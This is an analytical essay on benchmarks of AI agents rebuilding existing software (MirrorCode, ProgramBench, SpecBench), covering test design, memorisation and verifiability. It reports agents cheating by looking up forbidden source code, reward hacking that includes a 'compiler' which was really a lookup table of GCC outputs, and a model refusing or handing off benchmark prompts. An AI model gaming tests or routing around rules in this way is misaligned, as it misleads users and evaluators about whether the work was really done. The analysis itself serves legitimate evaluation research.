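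The 19 known regressions amount to about one for every 53,000 lines of the finished change. That is a low rate for a port of this size, but it includes only faults that somebody noticed in the first eight weeks, mostly before the stable release. It also doesn't measure what share of the translation faults the suite had missed. The team could have roughly estimated that share by running mutation tests on the Zig version before the port.

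## Benchmarks that ask agents to rebuild existing programs

The Bun port and the C compiler are single cases, each directed by an expert and reported by the company that sells the model, so neither shows how often agents succeed. Benchmarks can measure this because they give many agents the same tasks, allow no human help and score the results automatically. Four benchmarks require agents to build a whole program whose correct behaviour is already settled, but they differ in the materials they supply.

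| Benchmark | What defines the right behaviour | Tests the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | The original program, which the agent can run but not read, and its documentation | About two-thirds of them |
| ProgramBench | The original program, which the agent can run but not read, and its documentation | None |
| SWE-AGI | Written specifications | A public set |
| RepoMod-Bench | The original's source code | None |

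An agent working on SWE-AGI is like a programmer who has only the prose specification of the duration function and some examples. If these don't settle what "90m1h" means, the programmer can't run an old function to find out. In RepoMod-Bench, the agent can answer such questions by reading the source code, as the agents did in the Bun port, but it has to finish without seeing any results from the tests used to grade its work.

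The most useful comparison is between MirrorCode and ProgramBench. Both withhold the source code and let the agent run the original program, but only MirrorCode lets it see tests. Their first results, published less than two months apart, were very different.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR announced MirrorCode in April 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*) and launched the full benchmark in June (Epoch AI, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, language interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. One of the larger programs is pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code.

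Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the original developers' test suites, some come from real-world data, and some were written with help from language models. The new program's normal output and error messages must match the original's exactly. A timer that printed "5400 s" where the original printed "5400" would fail. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test, including the roughly one-third that the agent never saw.

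An agent could try to cheat by submitting a thin wrapper that passes each command on to the original program. To prevent this, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate scoring environment that doesn't contain the original. It also ran a trial in which it explicitly told agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded against the current version of the harness.

The best-known result is still Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild of gotree, a 16,000-line program with more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times faster if the estimate is right. Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at costs of $100 to $400.

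The best versions of gotree failed only one of the 2,001 tests, which covers an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI describes the result as near-perfect, but gotree remained unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. The benchmark has only 25 programs, so the 12-point gap between the top two models is three programs. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers. When a model failed a task, its program typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

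Across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one run that passed every test, and another four had a run that passed more than 99% of them. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. They also had particular trouble with part of the mathematics package giac and with mailauth, a library for authenticating email.

Reports differ on whether any model rebuilt one of the largest programs. The MirrorCode paper, in a passage Clark quotes, lists pkl among the programs that Opus 4.7 "successfully reimplemented", while The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. Both could be right if the paper counted near-perfect runs as successes, as Epoch AI did with gotree.

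MirrorCode's budgets were unusually large. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Newer models are not always cheaper. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

The launch scores are from June 2026, and Epoch AI has since adopted different rules for its running leaderboard, which uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents rebuild most of these in both Go, a widely used language, and Ada, for which models have been trained on much less code. They get three attempts at each program in each language, with up to 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and seven days per attempt. A model's score is the share of its attempts that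 are perfect, averaged across the 15 programs, so a program that it solves in three of six attempts counts as half.

These scores are not comparable with the launch scores. The average task is harder without the small programs, but most tasks now have ten times the original token budget. There is also a new time limit, which the 19-day run would have exceeded. A model could therefore score below 56% on the leaderboard and still be better than Opus 4.7 was at launch.

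Clark concludes from MirrorCode that an agent can work out how an unfamiliar program behaves purely by running it and then write its own version. But the agents in MirrorCode also had documentation and a large set of example tests. ProgramBench is a better test of Clark's idea because it gives agents no example tests.

### ProgramBench

ProgramBench covers 200 programs, so it used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of the preparation. For each open-source project, the agent compiled the program, wrote tests for it and removed everything from the documentation that would reveal how the code worked. ProgramBench then set the compiled program's permissions so that an agent being tested could run it but not open the file to reconstruct the code.

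The test-writing agent had far more information than the agents that later took the tests. It could read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests. It ran the program on varied inputs and turned the results into tests. It then measured which lines of code these tests ran and wrote more tests to reach the rest. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that looked only at whether the program reported an error, and the agent had to revise them. Yang and colleagues then discarded every test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass.

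This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. Their line coverage is similar to that of the developers' own test suites. For jq, a tool for processing structured data, both suites cover about 82% of lines. For the database tool atlas, the new tests cover 54% and the developers' tests 28%. For a program called jsonschema, the new tests cover 73% and the developers' tests 79%.

At launch in May 2026, none of the nine models fully solved any task. The results for five of them show that few tasks came close to being solved and that some agents made few calls, or requests to the model. Calls and costs are averages per task.

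| Model | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Programs that were hard for one model were generally hard for the others. The models scored best on simple command-line tools, such as the file manager nnn, and worst on large systems, such as the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

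The models also tended to put everything into a single file and to write longer functions than those in human-written programs. ProgramBench leaves every design decision to the agent, and Yang and colleagues present it as a test of software design as well as coding. But the tests only run the finished program, so a sprawling file and a well-organised project get the same score if they behave alike. The same was true of the tests for the C compiler that Lattner reviewed.

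Yang and colleagues also made the models use a different programming language from the original's, expecting this to make it harder to reproduce code remembered from training. The two Claude Opus models did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. Under this rule, models wrote 51% of their programs in Python, up from 36%. The researchers suggest that models may be bad at choosing a language that suits the task and their own abilities.

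In another ProgramBench trial, four models had unrestricted internet access, although their instructions still prohibited cheating. Nine language-model judges read the record of each attempt and decided by majority vote whether the agent had cheated. They flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT 5 mini on 1%. The percentages are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models with the highest rates. Most of the flagged agents had looked up the original source code. Although an agent doing a real port would usually be allowed to read that code, doing so defeats the purpose of ProgramBench, so the main evaluation blocks the internet.

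The score of zero lasted about a week, until Lieret (2026) announced on 12 May, in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, that GPT-5.5 had fully solved a task at each of two high reasoning-effort settings, using C at one and Python at the other. Lieret, one of the benchmark's creators, added that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every measure.

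Scores then rose steeply. In October 2026, a third-party copy of the leaderboard showed an agent passing at least 95% of tests on 70.5% of tasks, up from a best of 3% in May. That threshold is much easier to meet than a full solution, so the figure is not comparable to MirrorCode's 56%.

Readers of newer scores also need to check which model did the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some benchmark prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench it always did one or the other, so scores listed there under Fable 5 from that period do not measure Fable 5.

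### Are the ProgramBench tests fair?

The test-writing agent could read the source code, so it could find features that nobody would discover by running the program. An extreme example would be a timer that prints something else when given a secret password. An agent that sees only the timer and its manual has practically no chance of guessing the password, however capable it is.

Yang and colleagues considered this problem, but their audit found no test that used an undocumented flag or subcommand. The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* disputes this, reporting that the tests for seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, use two subcommands missing from the documentation given to the agent being tested. It also reports that the test-writing agent knew they were missing. If the post is right, the audit missed at least one case. The post does not estimate how many of the 200 tasks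 have the same problem.

In the discussion of the post, one participant noticed that the published test suites listed many tests as ignored because of "gold_fail", which apparently meant the original program had failed them. One task had 79 such tests, about 10% of its total. The participant concluded that something was wrong with how the researchers generated tests.

The paper largely answers this complaint. Its method discards tests that the original program doesn't pass reliably, and the label "ignored" suggests that these tests did not count towards the score. Some failures are also expected, for example from programs that print the current time. Discarding tests could still do some harm, because it may leave some features untested, but that would make a task easier to pass.

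The same participant thought the scoring might be broken, because Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%, apparently on a single task. A stronger model can score this low even when the tests are sound, because a program that crashes at startup or prints one unwanted line every time it runs will fail nearly every test.

Another objection in the discussion was that nobody had shown that people could do the tasks. If skilled programmers would also score zero, we learn little from an AI scoring zero. Yang gave a general reply in an interview with Snorkel AI, recalling that people had made similar comments about SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark that had also seemed impossible when it came out. Models later did well on SWE-bench, but that does not show that the ProgramBench tests are fair. GPT-5.5's full solution to one task is better evidence of fairness, but only for that task.

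The scoring rule makes even a few unfair tests important. Suppose one test in 1,000 is impossible to pass without seeing the source code, and such tests are scattered at random. The chance that a suite of 770 tests contains none is 0.999⁷⁷⁰, or about 46%, so more than half of the tasks would be impossible to solve fully. The rule that an agent must pass 95% of the tests is much less strict, because an agent can fail 38 of 770 tests and still meet it.

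The same arithmetic applies to an agent's own mistakes. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all 770 about once in 2,300 attempts. With a 99.9% chance per test, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Real failures tend to come in groups, since one missing feature can make dozens of tests fail, but a small improvement in an agent's work can still greatly increase the share of tasks it solves.

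### Why the first scores differed so much

Opus 4.7 was the best model on ProgramBench in May but solved none of its tasks, and in June it solved 56% of MirrorCode. MirrorCode's visible tests may explain the difference, but the benchmarks also differed in other ways.

| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Visible tests | About 66% | None |
| Output required | Identical to the original's | Depends on the test, such as certain words in the output |
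| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except for the largest programs; no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Requirement for a solved task | All tests passed | All tests passed |
| Opus 4.7's score | 56% solved | 0% solved; 3% with at least 95% of tests passed |

Program size does not explain the gap. The median ProgramBench program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has 212. If size had been the main obstacle, agents should have solved at least some of the small programs. The ProgramBench tests were also no stricter about output, since MirrorCode requires an exact match every time.

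Unfair tests could account for much of the zero, but they are a poor explanation for the 3%. To keep an agent below the 95% threshold by themselves, they would have to make up more than 5% of a program's tests in nearly all of the 200 tasks. The October figure makes this very unlikely. If a model passed at least 95% of the tests on 141 tasks (70.5%), then at most 5% of the tests in each of those tasks were unfair, unless the model remembered some of the original code from training and so knew about features it could not have discovered.

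Effort is a more promising explanation. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on a ProgramBench task, compared with $251 on its 14-hour gotree run. The formal limits can't be the main reason for the low spending, because Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 calls and GPT 5.4 only 16 in runs that allowed 1,000 steps. Most of these agents evidently stopped because they treated the work as finished. Spending more did not guarantee a better result, since Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much as Opus 4.7 and met the 95% threshold less often, though this compares different models.

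The agents' setup also affected the results. Yang and colleagues used the vendors' default settings and a deliberately minimal harness. The first full solution came from a model run at high reasoning settings, but that model was also newer than the GPT models in the paper. Chen and colleagues later raised pass rates on ProgramBench by having a separate agent explore each program before coding began. Their agents still had no visible tests, so at least part of the difficulty at launch came from how agents used the original program.

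Effort and visible tests are hard to separate, however, because a failing test gives an agent a good reason to keep working. A MirrorCode agent can run the scoring tool at any time. If 1,100 of 1,300 visible tests pass, the agent knows that the job is unfinished and which failures to fix. A ProgramBench agent has no such signal. Once its program handles every command the agent has thought of, the agent has to decide for itself whether it has explored enough, and in May most agents stopped far too early.

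Visible tests also indicate what the hidden tests are likely to check. In MirrorCode, both come from the same pool, so if a fifth of the visible gotree tests involve one file format, the agent can expect that format to matter in the hidden tests too. In ProgramBench, the agent has to guess which of a program's many options the tests will use. Knowing what the tests are likely to check would help less in a real port, where the goal is to satisfy users and the tests may not resemble what users do.

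In principle, a ProgramBench agent can make up for the missing tests through differential testing, comparing its new program with the original on a thousand inputs after every change. This provides everything visible tests do except a good choice of inputs. The steep rise in ProgramBench scores suggests that newer models have become much better at working this way, though the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from better testing rather than better coding, larger budgets or memory of the original code.

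A direct experiment on the value of a supplied test suite would be fairly simple. Researchers could show agents a random two-thirds of each ProgramBench suite, keep the model, harness and budget the same, and compare their scores on the remaining third with those of agents shown no tests. They could also run MirrorCode without its visible tests. Until someone does this, the launch scores are only weak evidence of that value, because the agents with visible tests also worked for much longer.

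The later ProgramBench scores count against the strong claim that delegation requires both a reference implementation and an existing test suite. By October, an agent with only a runnable program and its documentation could apparently rebuild most of the 200 programs well enough to pass 95% of tests it had never seen. But a program that passes 95% of its tests may be far from usable. In a suite of 770 tests, the 38 permitted failures could include every test of a feature that some users need daily, and Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw.

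## Competing explanations of why agents do well on these tasks

Better testing is only one possible reason for the rise in ProgramBench scores, and a company deciding what else to delegate needs to know which reason matters most. If agents do well because they can test their own code, they should do as well on a new program with good tests as on an old one. But benchmark scores poorly predict how well agents would handle the company's private software if they do well because they remember the original program from training. The four main explanations can all be partly true, but each predicts a different weakness.

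| Explanation | Agents should do much worse when |
|---|---|
| Agents check their work as they go and so recover from mistakes | They cannot run the code or its tests |
| Developers trained the models on tasks that a program can grade | No program can grade that kind of task, even if the agent gets good feedback while working |
| The work divides into small pieces that need little shared context | Each part depends on most of the others |
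| The model saw the original program in training | Nobody has ever published the program |

### Greenblatt's estimates and trials

Greenblatt's Redwood Research post combines the first two explanations, and much of its evidence consists of estimated time horizons. These measure how long a person would need to work on a task, not how long the agent runs, as AI Engineer (2025) points out in a summary of a conference talk. If an agent takes 14 hours to do a job that would take a person three weeks, it has completed a three-week task.

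For software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he tentatively estimated that the best public models as of 1 March 2026 could succeed half the time on tasks of between a month and several years in length (their 50% horizon). This assumes that the agent may spend roughly what the human labour would cost. His central guess was that this horizon is 20 times the one on METR's tasks, though he considered a factor well above 100 plausible.

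For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon (the length at which an agent succeeds nine times in ten) of only hours or days. That gap is too wide for a constant failure rate to explain. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work, its 90% horizon would be ln 0.9 / ln 0.5, or about 15%, of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of one year would then go with a 90% horizon of about eight weeks. Greenblatt attributes the gap to differences between tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of one year can do some year-long tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever, so retrying a failed task may not help much.

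Greenblatt also ran his own trials on tasks he did not identify. Two were software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. The agents often chose poor priorities and tended to stop before attempting difficult improvements, so Greenblatt had to prompt them to continue. He thought that 15 minutes of human advice per day of running time would have helped a lot.

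In another trial, agents did an AI research task in which they tried to improve something that people had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and at deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. This task was also easy to check, so a good check is evidently not enough for agents to do well. It helps most when an agent can reach the goal through many small improvements, each suggested by the last result.

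The limit Greenblatt emphasises most is that agents have poor "taste" and "judgment", meaning that they make poor decisions when the right one is not obvious. This was often the main obstacle on loosely specified software tasks, and it kept code quality low even on well-specified ones. He thought judgment was improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities, perhaps because models acquire it mainly from pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) or from practice in the same field. His experience was with models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have released several stronger ones since.

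### Checking during the work and during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a program such as a test suite does the scoring, developers can run millions of attempts without paying people to judge them.

The same kind of test can therefore help both at run time and in training. At run time, an agent porting the duration function may run the tests, see that "90m1h" gives the wrong total and fix the code. In training, a model may have practised thousands of similar exercises, which makes it more likely to handle "90m1h" correctly at the first attempt. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* describes both as searches that use a checker, the first for one solution and the second for a way of behaving that produces good solutions to many problems.

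Greenblatt says that his earlier forecasts went wrong partly because he had not properly allowed for this double benefit. To compare the two effects, he separates tasks that an agent can easily check for itself, tasks that only its trainers can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. A port would belong to the second group if the trainers had a test suite but the agent had to submit its code without running it. His impression is that performance drops much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. If he is right, checking at run time matters more than checking during training. But he offers no measurements for the three groups, and few people have reason to delegate a port without letting the agent run the code.

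He also considered whether METR's tasks looked harder only because the harness did not make agents write tests and work against them. He thought a better harness might make a moderately large difference, but that most of the gap came from the tasks themselves, which are harder to check and to improve step by step.

The effects of training and run-time checking are also difficult to separate because training can teach an agent to check. In ProgramBench (May 2026), agents could have compared their programs with the original thousands of times, but most stopped early. A model trained by reinforcement learning to keep comparing would score higher, and that improvement would fit both explanations.

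METR's *Research Update* (2025) argued that training on automatically scored tasks should make models better at those tasks than at others, so benchmarks would overstate how useful the models are in practice. It suggested that this partly explained why AI tools slowed developers down in a METR trial that included many hour-long jobs, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* adds that any automatically graded benchmark could also be used for training, so designing one that doesn't overstate the models' abilities would essentially require making more realistic exercises than the AI companies do.

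### Wei and Karpathy on what AI will automate first

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's "verifier's law" also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. A task is verifiable in this sense if:

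- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

A port with a good test suite comes close to meeting all five conditions. The old program defines correct behavior, and computers can test many versions at once and rank them by the share of tests they pass. A large suite may take longer than a few seconds to run. The fourth condition is the most doubtful, since the Bun port passed more than a million assertions and still contained at least 19 regressions.

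Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics competition or test cases with good coverage for a programming problem. On this view, a company that writes tests before delegating a job turns it into a different kind of task, one that is easier to check.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argues that computers in the 1980s automated work that people could specify as exact rules, while AI automates work that people can verify, because a model can practise it. To practise a task, the model must be able to restart it, attempt it many times efficiently and get an automatic score. Other abilities have to come from imitation or carry over from practised tasks, and he expects them to lag. In a later statement that Willison quotes, Karpathy gives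 verifiable rewards as one of two reasons why coding models have made "dramatic strides".

Wei's main evidence is that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include hardly any tasks that are difficult to check, and without those for comparison, we can't conclude that AI solved checkable tasks faster. The claim is still plausible because reinforcement learning needs a score. But as an explanation of why agents port software well, it covers only training. It doesn't distinguish a model that has practised porting from one that only gets to run the tests, or explain why agents made so little progress on Greenblatt's research task.

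### Work that a relay of newcomers could do

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that agents' horizons on these tasks may be shorter than they look. The commenter imagined an unlimited supply of programmers, each of whom works on a project for T hours and then leaves it to someone new. They proposed measuring a task by the smallest T that would let these programmers finish it, instead of by the total time people would need.

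Rebuilding a program with a reference and tests is very well suited to a relay of people who each work for a few days. A newcomer can work on one failing test using the same cycle that agents use, and can run the old program to see the correct behavior. The commenter thought such a relay could probably finish the kind of project Greenblatt described. If so, agents have shown that they can do a few days' work repeatedly, which is less than being able to do a year's work. The commenter thought agents' success on the longest tasks was due more to the work being easy to divide than to training, and expected less impressive results wherever a relay would struggle. A relay would also make many mistakes in anything the tests did not cover and leave code that was hard to maintain, and the commenter saw roughly the same faults in agents' work.

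Greenblatt accepted much of this, including that the horizon on the relay measure might well be only days. But he objected to the unlimited supply of labour, because he had assumed that agents could spend at most about what the human work would cost. He proposed limiting the relay to about 100 times the hours the task would normally take. He also argued that agents may become better at relays than people, because they read notes very quickly. Agents had already built Carlini's compiler in such a relay, with each session starting from only the code and the notes.

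A reader's comment under Epoch AI's newsletter describes most of the programs in the MirrorCode benchmark as collections of standard functions with little architecture. The description fits gotree, the program in the benchmark's best-known result. Gotree has more than 40 commands, so the estimated 80 to 680 hours of human work average at most about 2 to 17 hours per command. But the description seems too sweeping for a benchmark that includes language interpreters, in which one feature can affect many others.

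The Linux kernel episode in Carlini's experiment suggests that being able to divide work among agents matters separately from being able to check it. The agents had a clear check but stalled on work they could not split up. The case is still ambiguous, because the method that ended the stall also helped them locate faults. Work that divides well usually comes with separate checks for its pieces, so the two explanations tend to predict success on the same projects.

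The explanations lead to different predictions for software whose parts interact strongly. Greenblatt expects systems that do many things at once, or depend on intricate algorithms, to be much harder to build step by step. A test may immediately show that such a system is wrong, but fixing it requires understanding the whole system. If the division explanation is right, agents will struggle with these systems however good the tests are.

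### Programs the model may remember

MirrorCode withholds the source code from agents, but its programs are open source, so models have probably seen the code in training. An agent that appears to work out gotree's behaviour by running it may partly be relying on memorised code.

Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. If the screen is reliable, agents can rebuild a program without remembering it, and remembering it is not always enough. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation probably did not dominate the results but does not rule out that it contributed. It expects that agents will also be able to rebuild programs that the models have never seen.

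Memorisation could still contribute considerably. In an invented example, 15 programs show no signs of memorisation and agents rebuild 8 of them (53%), while 10 programs do show signs and agents rebuild 8 of those (80%). Both of Epoch AI's observations would hold, yet the success rate would be 27 points higher for the programs that show signs. The size of the difference therefore matters as well as the existence of exceptions. A fair comparison would also have to allow for difficulty, because models may be more likely to remember famous programs, which may also be larger.

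The Decoder reports that MirrorCode scores rose from about 30% to 56% in a year. Much of the programs' code was presumably already public when developers trained the older models. Newer models may have memorized more of it, but memorization would have to have increased a great deal to account for the whole rise.

When ProgramBench agents had to write in a different language from the original, the results were mixed. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a more extreme test, in which six agents attempted problems in four deliberately strange languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. Very little published code exists in such languages, so the best agents must have done more than repeat it. They could still have remembered how to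 solve a problem in Python and translated the method, as could an agent that rebuilds gotree in Ada.

Software with unpublished source code is a better test of whether agents need to remember the original. Greenblatt reports that some of the large tasks he saw agents complete had no solutions on the internet, and that in one of his own trials the agent's software competed with a closed-source program. This is good evidence that agents don't need to remember the original, although nobody else can check it without knowing what the tasks were.

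Memory of the old program matters less in an ordinary port than in MirrorCode. The agents that ported Bun could read all its Zig code, so they did not need to recall it. The risk is mainly in using an agent's scores on public programs to predict how it will do on private ones when the code is hidden in both cases.

### An experiment to separate the four

Hiding MirrorCode's visible tests would measure how much supplied tests help agents, but it would not separate the other explanations. A fuller experiment could use 60 programs of similar difficulty. Half would be public, and half would be private, either taken from companies or written for the experiment. Within each half, 15 would be toolkits of largely independent commands and 15 would be programs with strongly interacting parts, such as interpreters. To check that the two types differ, researchers could have programmers rebuild a few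 of each, with a new person taking over every day.

An agent would rebuild every program twice from the same documentation and the same file of recorded inputs and outputs. In one attempt it could run its code and test it against the recordings, while in the other it could only read and write files. The agent would need the recordings both times because withholding them would remove part of the specification as well as a check. Tests the agent never saw would determine whether it had succeeded.

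To test the effect of training, an AI company could compare two copies of the same pretrained model, one given reinforcement learning on automatically graded coding tasks and the other given the same amount of training on examples written by people. Outside researchers could try this only on a smaller scale, with a model whose weights are public.

If run-time checking is the main cause, success should fall sharply for all types of program when the agent cannot run its code. If the main cause is that the work divides into separate parts, agents should do badly on the interpreters even with tests. If it is memorisation, they should do much better on public programs than on private ones. If it is training, the copy trained on graded tasks should keep most of its lead even when it cannot run anything. These effects may also combine. For example, losing the tests should reduce success more on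 an interpreter than on a toolkit, because a mistake in one part of an interpreter can break the others.

With two models and two attempts per program, the experiment needs 240 runs. If each cost $251, as Opus 4.7's gotree run did, the total would be about $60,000, not counting the training or the new programs. The experiment would still detect only large effects of memory. With 30 public and 30 private programs and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 25 points could easily be chance.

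## Passing the visible tests without building the system

Running tests helps an agent recover from mistakes, but working to pass them makes the pass rate less informative. Suppose a program should handle 1,000 kinds of input and the test suite covers 50 of them. An agent's first draft handles 70% of both the tested and the untested kinds, so it passes 35 tests, and this 70% pass rate is a good estimate of how well the program works. The agent then repairs the 15 failures, and the program passes all 50 tests however the repairs were made. If they all corrected general mistakes, many of the failing untested kinds will now work too, but if each dealt only with the input in its test, 30% of the untested kinds will still fail.

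Passing the visible tests without building the system is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to check. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, by fixing one failing test after another and stopping when none are left.

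### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench*, a benchmark that the company Weco AI released in May 2026, measures this problem with two sets of tests per task. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and visible tests that each exercise a single feature. The held-out tests combine those features as a real user might. According to the researchers, these tests require nothing that the specification doesn't. The reference solution, which the agent can't access, passes both sets.

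The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for the purpose. Separate visible tests check whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might use all three features in one query, such as this one, which lists the departments with more than ten employees:

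```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10
```

An agent may write separate code for each feature. Its grouping code works in the visible test, which needs only one table, but fails on a query that joins two tables and groups the rows by a column from the second, because the joining code never passes that column on. One program that the researchers examined had this flaw. It passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

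### Program size, model ability and longer searches

Nearly every model could pass almost all the visible tests, so those tests did little to separate good programs from bad ones. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest models had a gap.

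Gaps tended to be larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, so at least one program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

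The larger programs also had far fewer visible tests per line. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average, or one per 96 lines, while tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, or one per 840 lines. Bun's suite had about one test for every nine lines of Zig. Some of the trend may therefore be due to sparse testing rather than program length, and a port with a suite like Bun's could have a much smaller gap.

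The researchers tried three strategies for deciding which version of a program an agent should improve next, and Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. The typical gap never disappeared as the search went on, and the worst gaps often grew. The same team found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on making programs for graphics chips run faster. The share of tasks in which only the visible measure improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

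### What the gap counts

The clearest case of cheating occurred when Codex was asked to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, where its "compiler" looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The harness selected versions by their visible score, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table. Codex used GCC only to copy answers, though it could have used it as a reference for testing the real compiler on new programs.

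Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the flawed programs the researchers inspected either had features that did not work together, as in the SQL database, or mishandled unusual cases. *SpecBench* counts all of these as reward hacking, though it accepts that the SQL agent was not cheating deliberately. The user gets a broken program either way, but a rule against cheating won't help an agent that failed to design the parts to fit together.

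Even a careful agent would probably score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones, because combining features is harder than implementing each one. Suppose every feature passes its visible test but fails in 5% of other situations. A held-out test that needs four features passes only if all four work. If failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The gap is then about 19 points, even though the agent never wrote anything just to satisfy a test.

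Some held-out tests also check behaviour that the visible tests leave out. Of the compiler task's 299 held-out tests, 61 contain invalid C programs that the compiler should reject, while the visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers. An otherwise perfect compiler without error checks would score about 20 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. The researchers ran these tests on the C compiler from Carlini's experiment, which was already known to accept invalid programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and nearly all of the difference came from missing error checks. The held-out score is overstated because 150 of those tests came from the GCC suite, which the compiler's developers had already used. If it passed all 150, it passed about 66% of the other 149.

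To see whether agents merely lacked the right feedback, the researchers added visible tests that combined features. On the SQL task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. More tests seem to help when an agent could have made the features work together but had no reason to try, and to help much less when the agent can't do it.

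These results apply most directly to new programs that an agent builds from a specification. In a port, the agent could run the SQL query above on the old database and see which departments it should list. MirrorCode agents, which could run the original program, rebuilt gotree almost perfectly, but they also had visible tests like the hidden ones and far larger budgets. SpecBench's 516 Claude Code runs averaged about $3 each, while the gotree run cost $251. Every SpecBench task has a reference solution, so researchers could let agents run it and measure how much the gap shrinks at the same budget.

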